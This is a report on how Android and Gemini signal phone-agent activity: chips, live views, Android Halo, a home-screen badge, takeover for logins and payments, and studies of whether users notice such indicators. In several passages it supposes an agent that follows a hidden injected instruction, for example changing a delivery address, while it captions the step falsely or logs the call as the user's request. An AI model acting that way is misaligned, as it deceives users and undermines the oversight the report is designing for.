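The system draws the camera indicator whenever an app uses the camera. This is the best part of the design, and it carries over to agents. Taps under Computer Control, calls to AppFunctions and taps from an accessibility service all pass through Android already, so the system can show an indicator without relying on the assistant to request one.

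A sensor suits a simple mark because it is either on or off. The user may care which app is listening, but ten seconds of listening is much like the next ten. An agent's actions differ far more from one moment to the next. During a grocery order, a mark copied from the camera indicator would work like this:

| What the agent is doing | The mark | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for eggs | On | Nothing more |
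| Waiting for her to choose a brand | On | That the task needs her |
| Changing the delivery address | On | The new address, before the agent saves it |
| Placing the order | On | The shop and the total, before the agent taps the button |
| Nothing, because the task has ended | Off | Whether it ordered anything |

The mark is the same in the first four rows. It changes only in the last, when it is too late to step in.

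Lighting the indicator separately for each action wouldn't help. Each use of the camera lights its indicator for at least five seconds. If each tap by the agent did the same and the agent tapped every four seconds, the indicator would never go out.

The music player's notice failed because people already knew what it showed. Similarly, a user who has just asked an agent to buy groceries knows it is running, so a plain indicator gives her no new information for most of the task. The indicator becomes useful when she has forgotten the agent or never started it, but only if she sees it. *Visual Attention and Privacy Indicators in Android* (Guerra, Milanese and colleagues) found that people often miss Android's camera and microphone icons.

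An indicator could instead stay small while the task goes as expected and become more prominent when something changes. Android can detect some of these changes by itself, such as the agent opening another app, a session running past ten minutes, or a session starting when nobody has touched the phone. But it can recognise the most important change, the tap that places the order, only if the grocer labels the button or the agent describes the step.

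A caption written by the agent is the easiest solution, and Gemini's live view already has one. But captions have the same weakness as the early foreground-service notifications, which apps wrote themselves. An agent following a hidden instruction to change the delivery address could caption the step "Checking delivery times". A safer layout would separate the system's information from the software's own description, as the Privacy Dashboard does. Android would show the names of the agent and the target app and the time since the user gave permission. The agent's caption would appear below, labelled as written by the agent.

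## The indicators that shipped with phone agents, 2024 to 2026

While Gemini works in an app, the user can follow the task through a notification and a live view of the app. Google also describes a chip at the top of the screen that the user can't dismiss. Android's code also contains a warning with "Wait" and "Stop" buttons and a way for the home screen to mark apps that an agent is using. In May 2026 Google announced another indicator, Android Halo, which shows agents' progress in the status bar. It had probably not released Halo by early December.

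### The notification and the live view

Google presented Gemini's control of other apps in February 2026, alongside Samsung's Galaxy S26. The feature began as a beta for users in the United States and Korea. Android Authority's *Gemini on Galaxy S26 and Pixel 10 can finally control other apps* (2026) compared Gemini's pop-up notification to Android's live activities, which update automatically during an event such as a delivery.

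In utzcoz's reading of the code, Android and the assistant together produce the live view that opens when the user taps "View progress":

1. Android runs the grocery app on the session's virtual display.
2. Android copies that display to a second one, which acts as a mirror.
3. The assistant shows the mirror in its own window, using a component that Android supplies.
4. If the assistant switches the option on, red circles appear where touches land and then fade.

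The same component can pass the user's own touches to the app, which is how she takes over.

Android supplies the mirrored screen, and Gemini adds the caption and the buttons. A user who reads "Checking delivery times" can look at the mirrored screen and see that the address field is open. This layout nearly separates the system's information from the agent's description. But the window belongs to the assistant, so the user still relies on the assistant to show the mirrored screen and leave it unaltered.

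Even an attentive user can miss a step. Android hides the on-screen keyboard on the virtual display and turns animations off. The agent can also insert a whole line of text at once, so a new delivery address can appear between glances. An agent that waits for Android's signal that the screen has settled gives the user at least two seconds to spot a change. A designer who expects users to supervise from the live view could have Android highlight any field the agent has just changed.

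### The chip that the user can't dismiss

Google says a "notification chip" makes clear when Gemini is running. The chip is supposed to remind the user that Gemini is still working after she leaves the live view. Google describes the chip in the present tense, but in May 2026 Android Authority's *Android Halo is Google's new way to keep AI agents from feeling* reported that real-time indicators for AI assistants were coming "soon", so an evaluator should check whether a given phone has the chip.

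Google hasn't said whether Android or Gemini draws the chip. Users can swipe away an agent's ordinary notifications, so either Android draws the chip or Android makes an exception for Gemini.

For Gemini, the difference matters mostly if the app has a bug, because a hidden instruction in a product description can mislead the model but doesn't rewrite the part of the app that shows the chip. A company that the user has less reason to trust could leave the chip out of its agent, and only a sign that Android draws would expose it. Google says that key parts of its AI security architecture are open source and that outside experts audit them, but doesn't say whether the chip is one of those parts.

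A newer setting may also hide the chip. According to Mint's *Google rolls out Android 17 QPR2 for Pixel phones*, the quarterly update that Google began distributing on 10 November lets users choose whether the status bar shows all notification icons, only priority ones or none. Someone who picks "none" wants a tidier screen and is probably not thinking about agents. If Android counts the chip as a notification icon, that choice would hide it even though the user never dismissed it.

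The check takes a few minutes on a real phone. The tester sets the icons to "none", starts a grocery order, goes to the home screen and looks for the chip. If it is there, the tester tries to swipe it away, then taps it and counts the steps to a stop button. Google's description doesn't cover the chip's wording or what happens when a user taps it.

### Marks on the home screen

A chip shows that an agent is working, but not necessarily in which app. In March 2026, utzcoz found that Android keeps a list of the apps running in Computer Control sessions and passes it to the home-screen app, which can then mark their icons. During the grocery order, the grocer's icon might carry a small badge.

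The list has two strengths as the basis for an indicator. Android compiles it from the apps open on the virtual display, so the assistant can't leave one out. Android also records which assistant is operating each app, so a badge could name the agent as well as mark the app. That would help users whose phones run several assistants or sessions.

Android only supplies the list, however, and the home-screen app controls how it is used. Galaxy phones come with Samsung's home-screen app, which users can replace with another company's. If the app's developer ignores the list, the icons stay unmarked. The user also has to be on the home-screen page with the grocer's icon to see the badge. This makes it a poor alarm, though she would see it just before she opened an app that an agent was using.

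### The "Wait" or "Stop" warning

The code also contains a warning about app launches. According to utzcoz's written description, it appears when an agent launches another app, but the diagram of its two buttons suggests a different reading. In the diagram, "Wait" closes the warning without opening the app, and "Stop" closes the virtual device on which the agent is working.

Suppose first that the agent triggers the warning by trying to open the user's messages while it is filling the cart in the grocery app. Android asks her what to do. "Wait" would be a strange label, since she has nothing to wait for. "Stop" would end the whole session when she may only want to keep the agent out of her messages.

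The buttons make more sense if the user sets off the warning by tapping the grocer's icon while the agent is using the app. "Wait" lets the agent keep using the app until it finishes the task. "Stop" ends the session so she can use the app herself.

Other details in the code support this second reading. The component that intercepts launches also keeps the list of apps under automation, which Android would need in order to notice that the user had tapped one of them. Android also has a separate notice for when it blocks a screen during an agent session, which would cover an agent straying into another app. The code also keeps a record of apps whose "automated launch" the user has already approved, which fits this reading less well. The user's own tap is the more likely trigger, but the published description doesn't settle it.

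If the user's tap triggers the warning, it keeps her from interfering with an agent she forgot was running and gives her a stop button drawn by Android. In that case, it would do nothing about an agent that moves into a second app. A tester could find out what triggers the warning by starting a grocery order and tapping the grocer's icon, then asking the agent to open an app it has no permission to use, and comparing the messages.

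The warning may not appear in either test. Developers can turn it on or off with a feature flag, so finding its code in Android doesn't prove that any phone on sale uses it.

### What Google announced as Android Halo

Google announced Halo at its developer conference on 19 May 2026. According to Google's *Stay in sync with your agent with Android Halo*, the indicator appears at the top of the screen when an agent takes on a task, goes into live mode or sends the user a message. Google's short clip showed it as a spark in the top right corner. On stage, Google called it a "dedicated home base for agents on your phone" (Droid Life, 2026), but 9to5Google (2026) thought it might be only a small visual tweak to show progress.

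Sameer Samat, who heads Android at Google, has since said that Halo can also ask the user for details and have her confirm what the agent is about to do, in a statement published in FutureFive's *Google previews Android Halo for AI agents on Android* (2026). The grocery agent could ask which brand of eggs she wants while she reads her email, and she could answer without leaving it. Android Authority's *Why I’m excited (and a little uneasy) about Android Halo’s always-on AI* (2026) praises this as an elegant way to avoid switching between apps, and likens it to Siri in iOS 27. Staying in her current app also means that she may approve a step without seeing the app where the agent will take it.

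Halo will work first with Gemini Spark, an agent that runs on Google's computers and can keep going with the phone's screen off. If Spark edits a document in the cloud, nothing happens on the phone for Android to detect, so the phone can show only what Spark reports. For this kind of work, Halo is closer to the notification that an app writes for its own foreground service than to the camera indicator.

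*Google shares more details about Android Halo and how it'll work* (Sharma, 2026) reports Samat's description of a window that holds Gemini and the app the user has chosen. The user can minimise the window to Halo, and the agent can't leave it to use other apps. Android could make Halo more reliable for tasks on the phone by keeping it lit for as long as that window exists, whatever the agent reports. Google hasn't said whether Halo will work this way.

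Google plans an interface that will let other companies' agents use Halo, but accounts differ on how open it will be. Samat promises that it will work "with whatever agent you choose", while Google's announcement refers to "other supported agents", which implies that someone will select them. In late July Android Authority expected rival assistants such as ChatGPT to connect "in markets like the European Union". Earlier that month, in *The more we learn about Android Halo, the more worried I become*, Triggs (2026) found no documented way for users to select another company's agent and no published requirements for developers of such agents.

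An open interface would give users one place to check for agent activity, whichever agent they use, but it would cover only agents whose developers choose to call it. An agent that operates apps through an accessibility service could tap the screen while Halo stays off, unless Android turns Halo on itself, since it relays those taps.

### Whether Halo had arrived by December

Samat said Halo would launch "later this year with an update to Android 17", and the 10 November update was an obvious candidate. Tom's Guide's *Your Pixel just got a ton of new features* covers the features Google announced for Pixel phones that month, including grocery orders and rides on the Pixel 10, but doesn't mention Halo. *Android 17 mejora la seguridad y estos son los Pixel compatibles*, from the Colombian technology site ENTER.CO, reports the Android 17 features that Google highlighted on 1 December, and Halo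 isn't among them. Google's *December Android Drop* lists seven new features, from emoji to a video maker, but not Halo.

These omissions don't prove that no phone had Halo, but Google would have had little reason to release it quietly after promoting it at its main conference of the year.

Meanwhile, Google made the agent available to more people. Financial Express' *Google November 2026 Pixel Drop* (2026) reported that background tasks were live in the United States, Britain and India, and Kumari reported that the expansion also included Japan. The new users had to rely on Gemini's existing indicators.

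| Agent and sign | Status | Where it appears | Who draws it | Can she dismiss it? | What it shows | Stop button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini: notification | Released March 2026 | Pop-up and notification list | Gemini | Not documented | A task is in progress | Reached through "View progress" |
| Gemini: live view | Released March 2026 | A window that she opens | Gemini, with Android's picture of the app | Yes, by leaving it | The app and the current step | Yes |
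| Gemini: chip | Described by Google in 2026 | Top of the screen | Not documented | No, according to Google | Gemini is running | Not documented |
| Computer Control agents: home-screen mark | In Android's code by March 2026 | Home screen | Home-screen app, from Android's list | Not documented | An agent is using this app | None described |
| Computer Control agents: launch warning | In Android's code by March 2026 | On screen when an app launches | Android | Yes, with "Wait" | Probably that an agent is using the app | Yes |
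| Gemini Spark and others: Halo | Announced May 2026, probably unreleased in early December | Status bar | Android provides the place, the agent the messages | Not documented | Progress, questions and results | Not documented |

Only the live view and the launch warning have their own documented stop buttons. A user who is reading her email sees neither, so she has to notice the notification or the chip and then find the button.

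### Oversight or engagement

Triggs suspects that Halo will also serve to promote Google's AI. Triggs thinks even casual users would find the icon "a constant reminder to engage", and that Google would rather they used its AI than a competitor's. But Triggs is also somewhat optimistic that Halo will help people keep track of their agents.

Google's reasoning is that agent tasks can take a long time. Samat says in the FutureFive statement that an agent planning a trip through several cities needs a while and may have to ask the user questions or have her confirm an action. With a fixed place for these exchanges, she does not have to reopen the assistant to check its progress. According to the announcement, she can also see progress without interrupting what she is doing.

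Google's Halo icon could both report the agent's activity and promote its features, depending on when it appears. Google gives three occasions for showing it. Users should know about two of them, starting a task and going into live mode. The third is a message from the agent, which could be a question about the delivery address or a suggestion to let Gemini plan the user's weekend. If Halo appears for both kinds of message, users have a reason to ignore it.

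An icon that stays in place when no agent is working would be worse. It would advertise the assistant, as Triggs fears, and the user could no longer learn anything from it, since it would look much the same before, during and after the grocery order. The icon is most useful for oversight if it appears only when an agent is acting or needs an answer. Once Halo is on sale, an evaluator can test whether it works this way by leaving a phone without tasks for a few days and noting each time the icon appears and why.

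Letting users turn Halo off would remove the annoyance but also the sign. Samat describes Halo as a place where users "can choose to keep tabs" on tasks, which sounds optional. Google says users can't dismiss the chip, and it hasn't explained whether Halo will replace the chip or sit beside it. If an optional Halo replaces it, users will lose the one sign that is supposed to stay.

### The Agents page

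The indicators described so far appear while an agent is working. The Agents page in Android's settings instead lists the agents that are able to act. Android Authority found the page in the August test version, under "Security & privacy" and then "Privacy controls". It was empty except for a prompt to install an agent. Pixel phones come with Gemini, so either Google hadn't connected the page yet or it didn't count Gemini as an agent for this purpose.

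The page has since left testing. Mint lists an "Agents dashboard" among the privacy changes in the November update but doesn't describe its contents. An evaluator should open it on a phone that has already completed a Gemini task, to check whether it includes Gemini, the agent the phone's owner is most likely to have used.

A complete list would be most useful for finding agents the user has forgotten or never knew about, such as one a relative installed. It would help little with the grocery order, because it shows what an agent is allowed to do, not what it is doing at the moment.

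### The promised history of assistant activity

Google says that the Privacy Dashboard will "soon" show which AI assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used, so users who missed the indicators could check later. A test version of Android 17 already had new explanatory text for this tracker, according to *Android 17'nin 2. Beta Sürümü Yayımlandı*, a report by the Turkish technology site Webtekno. The reports on the November and December updates don't mention the tracker itself.

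The November update did add a different log, for Private Compute Core, a sealed-off part of Android that runs features such as live captions and suggested replies. According to Android Authority, it records data leaving that area, and users can keep the record for up to three days, or a more detailed version for up to 12 hours. It wouldn't show that an agent had opened the grocery app.

Android's record of AppFunctions calls is better than the activity record Google has promised. According to utzcoz, whenever an agent calls another app's function through AppFunctions, Android stores the names of the agent and the app, the time, and how long the call took. The entry can also link to the conversation that led to the call, and Android keeps it for seven days. For Computer Control, utzcoz describes only a list of the apps currently under automation, which changes as the agent opens and closes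 them. Google would have to save that list over time to include the grocery order in a history.

The AppFunctions record includes a reason for each call, for example that the user asked for it or had scheduled it. The agent supplies this reason with its request, so the field deserves less trust than the others. An agent that had followed a hidden instruction could still record the call as the user's own request. A screen that displays the record should label the reason as supplied by the agent.

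The promised 24 hours may also be too short. Suppose the agent places an unwanted order at 6 p.m. on Friday and the groceries arrive on Sunday morning. The entry disappeared on Saturday evening, so the user can't tell from the dashboard whether the agent, a family member or a thief placed the order. A seven-day history would still include the entry, but the user would need more than the names of the assistant and the app, since Gemini could have opened the grocery app only to check the price of eggs.

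## Whether users notice a small on-screen indicator

Suppose Gemini is still working in the grocery app while the user reads her email. A chip at the top of the screen can protect her only if she looks at it, notices it, understands that an agent is at work, and acts on it, for example by opening the live view and tapping "Stop task". People can look at a mark without noticing it, or notice it without knowing what it means.

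No published experiment appears to have tested a phone indicator for AI agent activity. Researchers have tested camera and microphone indicators, but most of those experiments cover only part of this sequence, and "noticed" can mean anything from glancing at the indicator to correctly explaining it.

### Eight seconds at the top of the screen

In their 2024 experiment, Guerra and colleagues used phone cameras to track the eyes of 29 university students. The students alternated between three quizzes, which made light demands on their attention, and three games, which kept them focused on one part of the screen. Within three seconds of the start of each task, a mark appeared at the top of the screen and stayed for eight seconds. It had one of three designs:

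- a copy of Android's standard camera or microphone icon
- a pulsing disk that alternated between green and yellow
- a small coloured bar that slid along the top edge and faded out

The paper reports how long students looked at each mark on average, not how many of them saw it.

| Design | Average time looking at it, quiz | Average time looking at it, game |
|---|---|---|
| Standard icon | 0.97 seconds | 0 seconds |
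| Pulsing disk | 2.11 seconds | 0.22 seconds |
| Moving edge | 0.01 seconds | 0 seconds |

During the games, none of the students included in the analysis looked at the standard icon or the moving edge. The disk did best in the quizzes, where students looked at it for about a quarter of the time it was visible, but it also failed in the games.

An average of one second could mean that every student looked for a second or that half of them looked for two. The moving edge is the only design whose quiz average shows more about how many students looked. That average was 11 milliseconds across at most 29 students, and the researchers counted a student as looking only if the looks added up to at least 150 milliseconds, so at most two students could have met that threshold.

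The researchers suggest that the cause in the games was inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task miss something unexpected in plain view, sometimes even when their eyes pass over it. An eye tracker records only where the eyes point, so it can't detect that kind of miss. Nor can it detect when someone notices a pulsing disk from the corner of her eye.

All the students in the experiment did the tasks in the same order, with the standard icon in the first quiz and the moving edge in the last, so practice or boredom may have affected the ranking of the designs. The researchers excluded 40 of the 174 observations, mostly because students finished a task too quickly, often before the mark appeared. The eye tracking was also rough, and any gaze within 250 pixels of a mark counted as a look. These weaknesses make the ranking uncertain but are unlikely to explain so wide a gap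 between quizzes and games.

### People who knew about the dot and still missed it

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators* (Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could say afterwards that an app had used the camera or microphone. The 120 Android users in the analysis tried simulated versions of four popular apps on their own phones. Two tasks obviously used a sensor: taking a photo in WhatsApp and making a voice call in Messenger. In the other two, the use was hidden. The simulated Twitter turned on the camera while people posted a tweet, and the simulated Spotify turned on the microphone while they looked for a song.

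Each participant saw Android's indicator in two of the four tasks. Before starting, they had all read about it and tried it in a demonstration, along with other new Android features so that the indicator wouldn't stand out.

With the indicator on the screen, 4 of 63 people detected hidden camera use and 2 of 57 detected hidden microphone use, or 5% overall. This is a strict measure, since participants had to report the use and say when it happened. When people took a photo, 53 of 57 recognised the camera use with the indicator and 58 of 63 without it. The indicator made almost no difference there because the preview already showed that the camera was on.

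The hidden microphone task came last. Participants had already answered questions about camera and microphone use after each of three earlier tasks, so they had good reason to watch for it, but 55 of 57 missed it.

The researchers then showed participants still pictures of the task, including one with the indicator, and asked again. Only 6 of the 59 who had missed the camera and 4 of the 55 who had missed the microphone now gave the right answer. Inattentional blindness can't explain the remaining wrong answers, because these people were no longer absorbed in a task. Some may not have spotted such a small dot even in a still picture, some may not have connected it with the sensor, and some may have confirmed their first answer just to move on.

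Experience didn't help much either. Only 4 of the 33 people who already used Android 12 or later detected the hidden use. The researchers found no sign that education, a computer science background or concern about privacy made a difference, but with only six detections in total, they could have found only a very large effect.

### A larger notice, with words

Guerra and colleagues then tested a pop-up that named the app and showed a red icon for the sensor. It stayed for five seconds and didn't block the app. It also had a red progress bar, and red bands widened and narrowed at the sides of the screen. Another 38 people did the same four tasks, seeing the pop-up in some and the standard indicator in others.

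With the pop-up, 16 of 19 people detected the hidden camera use, compared with none of 19 with the standard indicator. For the microphone, the figures were 11 of 19 and 4 of 19. Some of these people had also taken part in the first experiment, but that advantage applied to both designs. The pop-up was larger, moved more and included text, so the experiment can't show which of these changes helped.

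*Seeing is Believing* (Guerra, Milanese and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, tested the pulsing disk with 14 people as they watched videos and used apps, and again found that it had limits. Gaze maps showed that people concentrated on text and on moving elements near the centre of the screen, and ignored still elements at the edges. The researchers therefore designed an animated pop-up with text at the top centre. The abstract reports that the pop-up significantly increased attention and retention but doesn't give the size of the increase, so the 2023 figures are a better guide to how large the benefit is.

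Given these findings, users may easily miss a small, still chip in the status bar. The spark in Google's clip of Halo appears in the top right corner, where Android also puts its camera icon.

### Seeing a light without knowing what it means

Portnoff, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Somebody’s Watching Me?*, came closer to separating looking, registering and understanding. They tested the small blue light beside a laptop's webcam on 98 people, who didn't know the purpose of the study. Participants read a text, wrote an essay, played a game or watched a talk. At a random moment, the webcam recorded for ten seconds and its light came on. The researchers then measured the response in three ways:

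- When they asked whether anything unexpected had happened, 28% of participants mentioned the light or the webcam.
- When they offered a list of possible events, 45% chose the light.
- In the recordings, 49% of participants looked at the camera. Four of the 98 had refused to let the researchers use theirs.

The first two figures differ because some people either noticed the light but didn't think it worth mentioning or guessed when they saw it on the list. The gap was widest among those who watched the talk: only 2 of 22 mentioned the light unprompted, but 10 (45%) chose it from the list. The share of people reported to have "noticed" an indicator therefore depends on which question the researchers asked.

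All of these figures dropped to 5% or less when the webcam turned on again while participants filled in a paper questionnaire in front of the laptop. A user who puts her phone on the kitchen counter while an agent shops for her is in a similar position.

Unlike the eye-tracking study, this experiment found no clear difference between playing a game and the other computer tasks. This may be because Portnoff's participants played 2048, a number puzzle with no clock, so they could look up whenever they liked. With only 20 to 28 people per task, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a real difference. Users who notice an indicator in a test with a slow puzzle may still miss it during a fast game.

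Not everyone who noticed the light understood it. Of the 44 people who chose the light from the list, 20 didn't also choose "The webcam began recording". Some of them may not have realised they could choose more than one answer.

The researchers then tested a much bolder sign with 81 people watching the talk. For some, a translucent red camera symbol filled the screen, blinked three times, then shrank into the top right corner and kept blinking. The others saw only the blue light.

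| Response while watching the talk | Light only (37 people) | Light and red symbol (44 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the sign unprompted | 16% | 66% |
| Chose the sign from a list | 41% | 93% |
| Said that the webcam had recorded | 38% | 25% |

The symbol more than doubled the share of participants who noticed the sign. Among those who noticed it, the share who understood it fell from 38% to 25%, but this drop could be due to chance. Some participants remembered red arrows or shapes and didn't recognise a camera. The pop-up in the 2023 experiment had words, and its designers had explained it beforehand, so it may have done better partly because it was easier to understand.

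An icon for an agent is harder to understand than a camera symbol because there is no familiar picture of an agent. A user could mistake a spark icon for decoration or for a button that opens the assistant.

### What people do about it

None of these experiments recorded whether people tried to stop the camera or the app, so the evidence on whether people act comes from self-reports. Portnoff and colleagues also surveyed 492 people online, 19 of whom reported that their webcam light had once come on when they weren't using the webcam. Eighteen thought this was normal or due to human error. The remaining respondent had ransomware on the laptop and covered the webcam with tape.

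When asked what they would do if their webcam began recording unexpectedly, the lab participants imagined doing much more. They most often said they would cover the lens or seek help, and one said they would throw the computer out of the window. The contrast suggests that people who see an unexplained light tend to find a harmless explanation. A user who sees an unexpected agent icon may likewise assume that Gemini is updating itself.

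Hassib, Abdelmoteleb and Khamis (2020), in *Are my Apps Peeking?*, asked 15 people to read articles on a phone while notices about the front camera appeared as a notification, a coloured frame around the screen, or a small window showing the camera's picture. Participants knew what the study was about. After each article, they estimated how many notices had appeared, but the paper doesn't report how accurate the estimates were, so it gives no noticing rate to compare with the other studies.

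It does report participants' opinions of the notices. They found the notification easiest to understand, with a median rating of 7 out of 7. The frame scored lowest, at 4.75, although it interrupted them least. All but one found notices with sound annoying. They preferred vibration to sound, at least with notifications, and vibration might alert a user who isn't looking at her phone. One participant preferred the camera picture because notifications arrive from so many apps that he might ignore them.

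All 15 said they would check the app's privacy policy if they saw such a notice. That might be sensible when an app uses the camera too often, but it would be far too slow when an agent is about to place an order.

### What carries over to a phone agent

How far the 5% figure applies depends on whether the user knows that the agent is running. A user who has just asked the agent to order groceries is like the people who took a photo in WhatsApp and knew the camera was on with or without the indicator. A user whose agent has opened a session she didn't ask for is like the people whose music app secretly turned on the microphone. A user who has forgotten about a session is somewhere in between. A phone maker that tests its indicator only on people who have just started a task will therefore overestimate how well it informs users.

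An agent's chip also stays on screen much longer than the marks in these experiments. If a user had a 5% chance of noticing it in each ten-second interval, independent of the others, her chance of noticing it at least once in a ten-minute session would be about 95%. But the intervals may not be independent. In the webcam experiment, all 46 people who looked at the camera did so within the first four seconds, and 33 of them looked immediately. If people look because something has changed, a chip that appears once and then stays still for ten minutes might be noticed little more often than one that disappears after ten seconds.

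The real figure probably lies between these extremes. Over ten minutes, the user may finish her game, check the time or switch apps, all reasons to look at the top of the screen. The experiments were too short to include such moments. But the longer the chip stays on screen, the more time she has to get used to it, the same habituation that weakens people's responses to prompts.

When an agent session starts, a pop-up at the top centre of the screen could read "Gemini is using Blinkit" for five seconds, then shrink to a chip that keeps the grocery app's name. Android could show the pop-up again at a natural break, when the user next unlocks the phone or switches apps. To avoid annoying people who order groceries every week, it could do this only for unusual sessions. The studies support using text, movement and a central position, but nobody seems to have tested this combination for agents.

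Even a well-designed indicator can't give the user time to stop a quick action. In the eye-tracking study, the first look came on average 1.8 seconds after the disk appeared and 2.2 seconds after the standard icon did. An agent can tap a button in that time, before the user has begun to work out what the indicator means. An indicator is more useful for stopping a mistake that takes several minutes, such as filling a cart with the wrong items.

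### How to test an agent's indicator

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) compares an agent's chat with and without a dock called Sidecar, partly to see how the dock affects users' attention and focus. Sidecar gives users decisions and suggestions to work on while they wait, so it does not serve as a warning. *Sidekick* (2026) is about how computer-use agents should communicate with people who are multitasking, which is more relevant to whether users step in than to whether they notice an indicator.

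An evaluator could adapt the older experiments to test a chip directly:

1. Participants ask the agent to order groceries, then play a fast game or read email on the same phone.
2. After the order is finished, the agent starts a second session that nobody requested, in a different app. Half the participants see the chip for it, and half see nothing.
3. The phone records where they look and whether they open the live view or tap "Stop task".
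4. Afterwards, the evaluator asks whether anything unexpected happened, then offers a list that includes events that never took place.
5. Finally, participants see a picture of the chip and say what it means and which app the agent was using.

The group without a chip shows how many people report seeing one by guessing. The open question comes before the list, because the list would give away the answer. Small groups support only rough conclusions. If none of 20 people notice the chip, the true rate of noticing could still be as high as about one in seven.

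## Handing control back for logins, payments and confirmations

An indicator relies on the user to notice when she is needed. For some steps this isn't enough, and the agent has to stop and ask her to take over. Gemini does this at the checkout page of the grocery order, and may have to do it earlier if the grocery app has signed her out.

### How the user takes over

According to Google, the user takes over by tapping "Take control" in the live view, then does her part in the app. She can do this when Gemini prompts her to or when she doesn't like what she sees.

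In utzcoz's reading of the code, Android gives the assistant two ways to hand over:

- The assistant makes the live view interactive. The app stays on the virtual display. The assistant's window works out which point in the app each touch corresponds to, and a touchscreen that exists only in software delivers it there.
- The assistant moves the app to the phone's real screen, where the user operates it like any app she opened herself.

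Google's instructions fit both the live view and the real screen, but the difference matters when the user has to type a password. In the live view, her touches pass through the assistant's window before they reach the grocery app, and Android hides the on-screen keyboard on the virtual display. Android may allow the keyboard during a takeover, though utzcoz doesn't describe a way to do this. If the assistant offered its own text box and inserted the text for her, it would hold her password in readable form. On the real screen, she uses her normal keyboard and her input doesn't pass through the assistant.

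The agent also has to stop tapping while she works. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024), a survey, warned that a user who moves the mouse or edits a field can disrupt an agent working on the same screen. The interactive live view carries the same risk because the user and the agent have separate software touchscreens that send input to the same app, and utzcoz mentions no rule that shuts off the agent's while she uses hers. If both edit the delivery address at once, the grocer could receive a mixture of the two edits. Android could prevent this by ignoring the agent's input from when she takes control until she gives it back.

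### Whether the agent sees what she types

Google tells users to enter sign-in and payment details in the app and never in the chat, but it doesn't promise on its help page that Gemini stops taking screenshots while they do so. It is also unclear from the code whether Gemini stops. According to a comment in e Foundation's copy of the code, the screenshot function returns the latest picture of the session's display, or nothing if none is available. There is no exception for takeovers in the comment or in utzcoz's description.

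The safest assumption is therefore that the assistant can capture whatever the user types while the app is on the virtual display. Moving the app to the real screen should end this, since the function covers only the session's virtual display.

A card number usually appears in full on screen, unlike a password, which is normally shown as dots. People as well as software may see the number. Trained reviewers look at screenshots from Gemini's work in apps if the "Keep Activity" setting is on, according to a notice Android Authority found in the Google app.

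The grocer may be able to protect its customers by marking its app's login page as secure. Android blocks screenshots of secure windows and keeps them off non-secure displays, such as a television the phone is casting to, according to Google's *Secure sensitive activities*. Google's guide to Computer Control compares the virtual display to casting, but the comparison doesn't establish that Android treats the virtual display as non-secure. If it does, the agent can't see the marked page, and the live view would probably be blank for the user too, so she would need the app on her real screen. A developer can test this by marking a page as secure and sending an agent to it.

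An evaluator without access to the code can try a different test. During a takeover, the evaluator types a nonsense word into the delivery notes field, deletes it, gives control back and asks the agent what the word was. A correct answer proves that the agent was still capturing input. A wrong answer doesn't rule this out, because the agent may have captured the word without passing it to the model.

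### How the agent learns that it may resume

Google's instructions for taking control end with "Complete your steps" and don't name a button for giving control back. Android doesn't seem to notify the assistant when a takeover ends, either. The session messages that utzcoz lists report that a session is pending, was created, was closed or couldn't start, so the assistant has to provide a button or work out from the screen that the user has finished.

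An agent that reads the screen to tell when the user has finished must take screenshots during the takeover, when they do the most harm. This method is also unreliable. If a grocery app asks for a password and then for a code from a text message, an agent that waits for the login page to change would resume between the two steps. A "Continue task" button lets the agent stop taking screenshots until the user taps it, and the task stays paused if the user forgets.

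When the agent resumes, it needs to look at the app again, because the user may have changed more than she was asked to. For example, if she removed the milk from the cart, an agent that follows its old plan might put it back.

Once a user signs in to an account for an agent, the agent can use whatever the account holds, such as a saved card, even if it never sees the password. When it asks the user to sign in, the agent should therefore say what it will do afterwards, so the user can judge whether the task is worth giving it that access.

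### The steps that Google reserves for the user

Google divides sensitive steps into those the user carries out and those she only has to approve.

| The user does it herself | The agent does it after she says yes |
|---|---|
| Entering passwords, payment details and similar information | Sending a message, for example to a driver |
| Signing in to an app | Changing details, for example a delivery address |
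| Creating an account | |
| Finalising a transaction | |

The left column contains secrets and commitments. The rule for transactions probably matters most in practice. Computer Control works with the data already in an app, so the user will often be signed in with a saved card. A single tap on "Pay now" then spends her money without anyone having to type anything secret.

In a takeover, the user sees the grocer's own checkout page, with the total and address, but a confirmation may show her only the agent's description of the step, which is no more reliable than its captions. A confirmation is safer if it shows the relevant part of the app's screen next to the agent's question.

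Google's guide for developers adds another use for takeovers, "contents that require acknowledgements". New terms of service or an allergen warning would fit. An agent can tap "I agree", but then the user hasn't read what she agreed to.

Some steps don't fall clearly under either heading. A trial of the grocer's membership is free today but requires payment next month. Deleting a saved address or cancelling a delivery may be hard to reverse, even though neither is a purchase. Google's lists also don't cover choices of taste, such as which of two equally cheap cartons of eggs to buy.

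### Pausing when the user has a choice to make

Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied that last kind of decision in *Morae*. They first gave a web agent to four blind or low-vision people for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks, but it got only 189 right and failed at 113. In the other 182, the user had left something open, such as a travel date, or several options matched the request, and the agent had picked one or kept a default without asking. In interviews, the participants said that in 95% of such cases they hadn't known there was a choice.

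Morae, the agent that the team then built, decides at each step whether to pause:

1. It first carries out actions that bring the options into view, such as sorting sparkling water by price.
2. It asks itself whether several options match the request and whether the user left out something that matters.
3. If the answer to either is yes and it has enough detail for her to decide, it pauses. If it lacks the detail, it gathers more.
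4. If nothing is unclear, it carries on.

The team tested this rule on 256 web tasks, half of which required a pause, and ran each task three times. They compared Morae with an agent that had only been told to pause when a choice was unclear, and with Operator, OpenAI's browser agent.

| Agent | Success when a pause was needed | Success when none was needed | Share of needed pauses it made | Share of its pauses that were right |
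|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to pause | 18.0% | 33.1% | 18.6% | 60.0% |
| OpenAI Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 69.8% | 59.7% |

The agent that relied on an instruction to ask when in doubt missed four out of five needed pauses. Morae made more of the needed pauses than Operator but did worse on tasks that needed none. Overall, Morae succeeded in 55.2% of tasks and Operator in 53.1%, a gap small enough to be chance. About 40% of each agent's pauses came too early or weren't needed.

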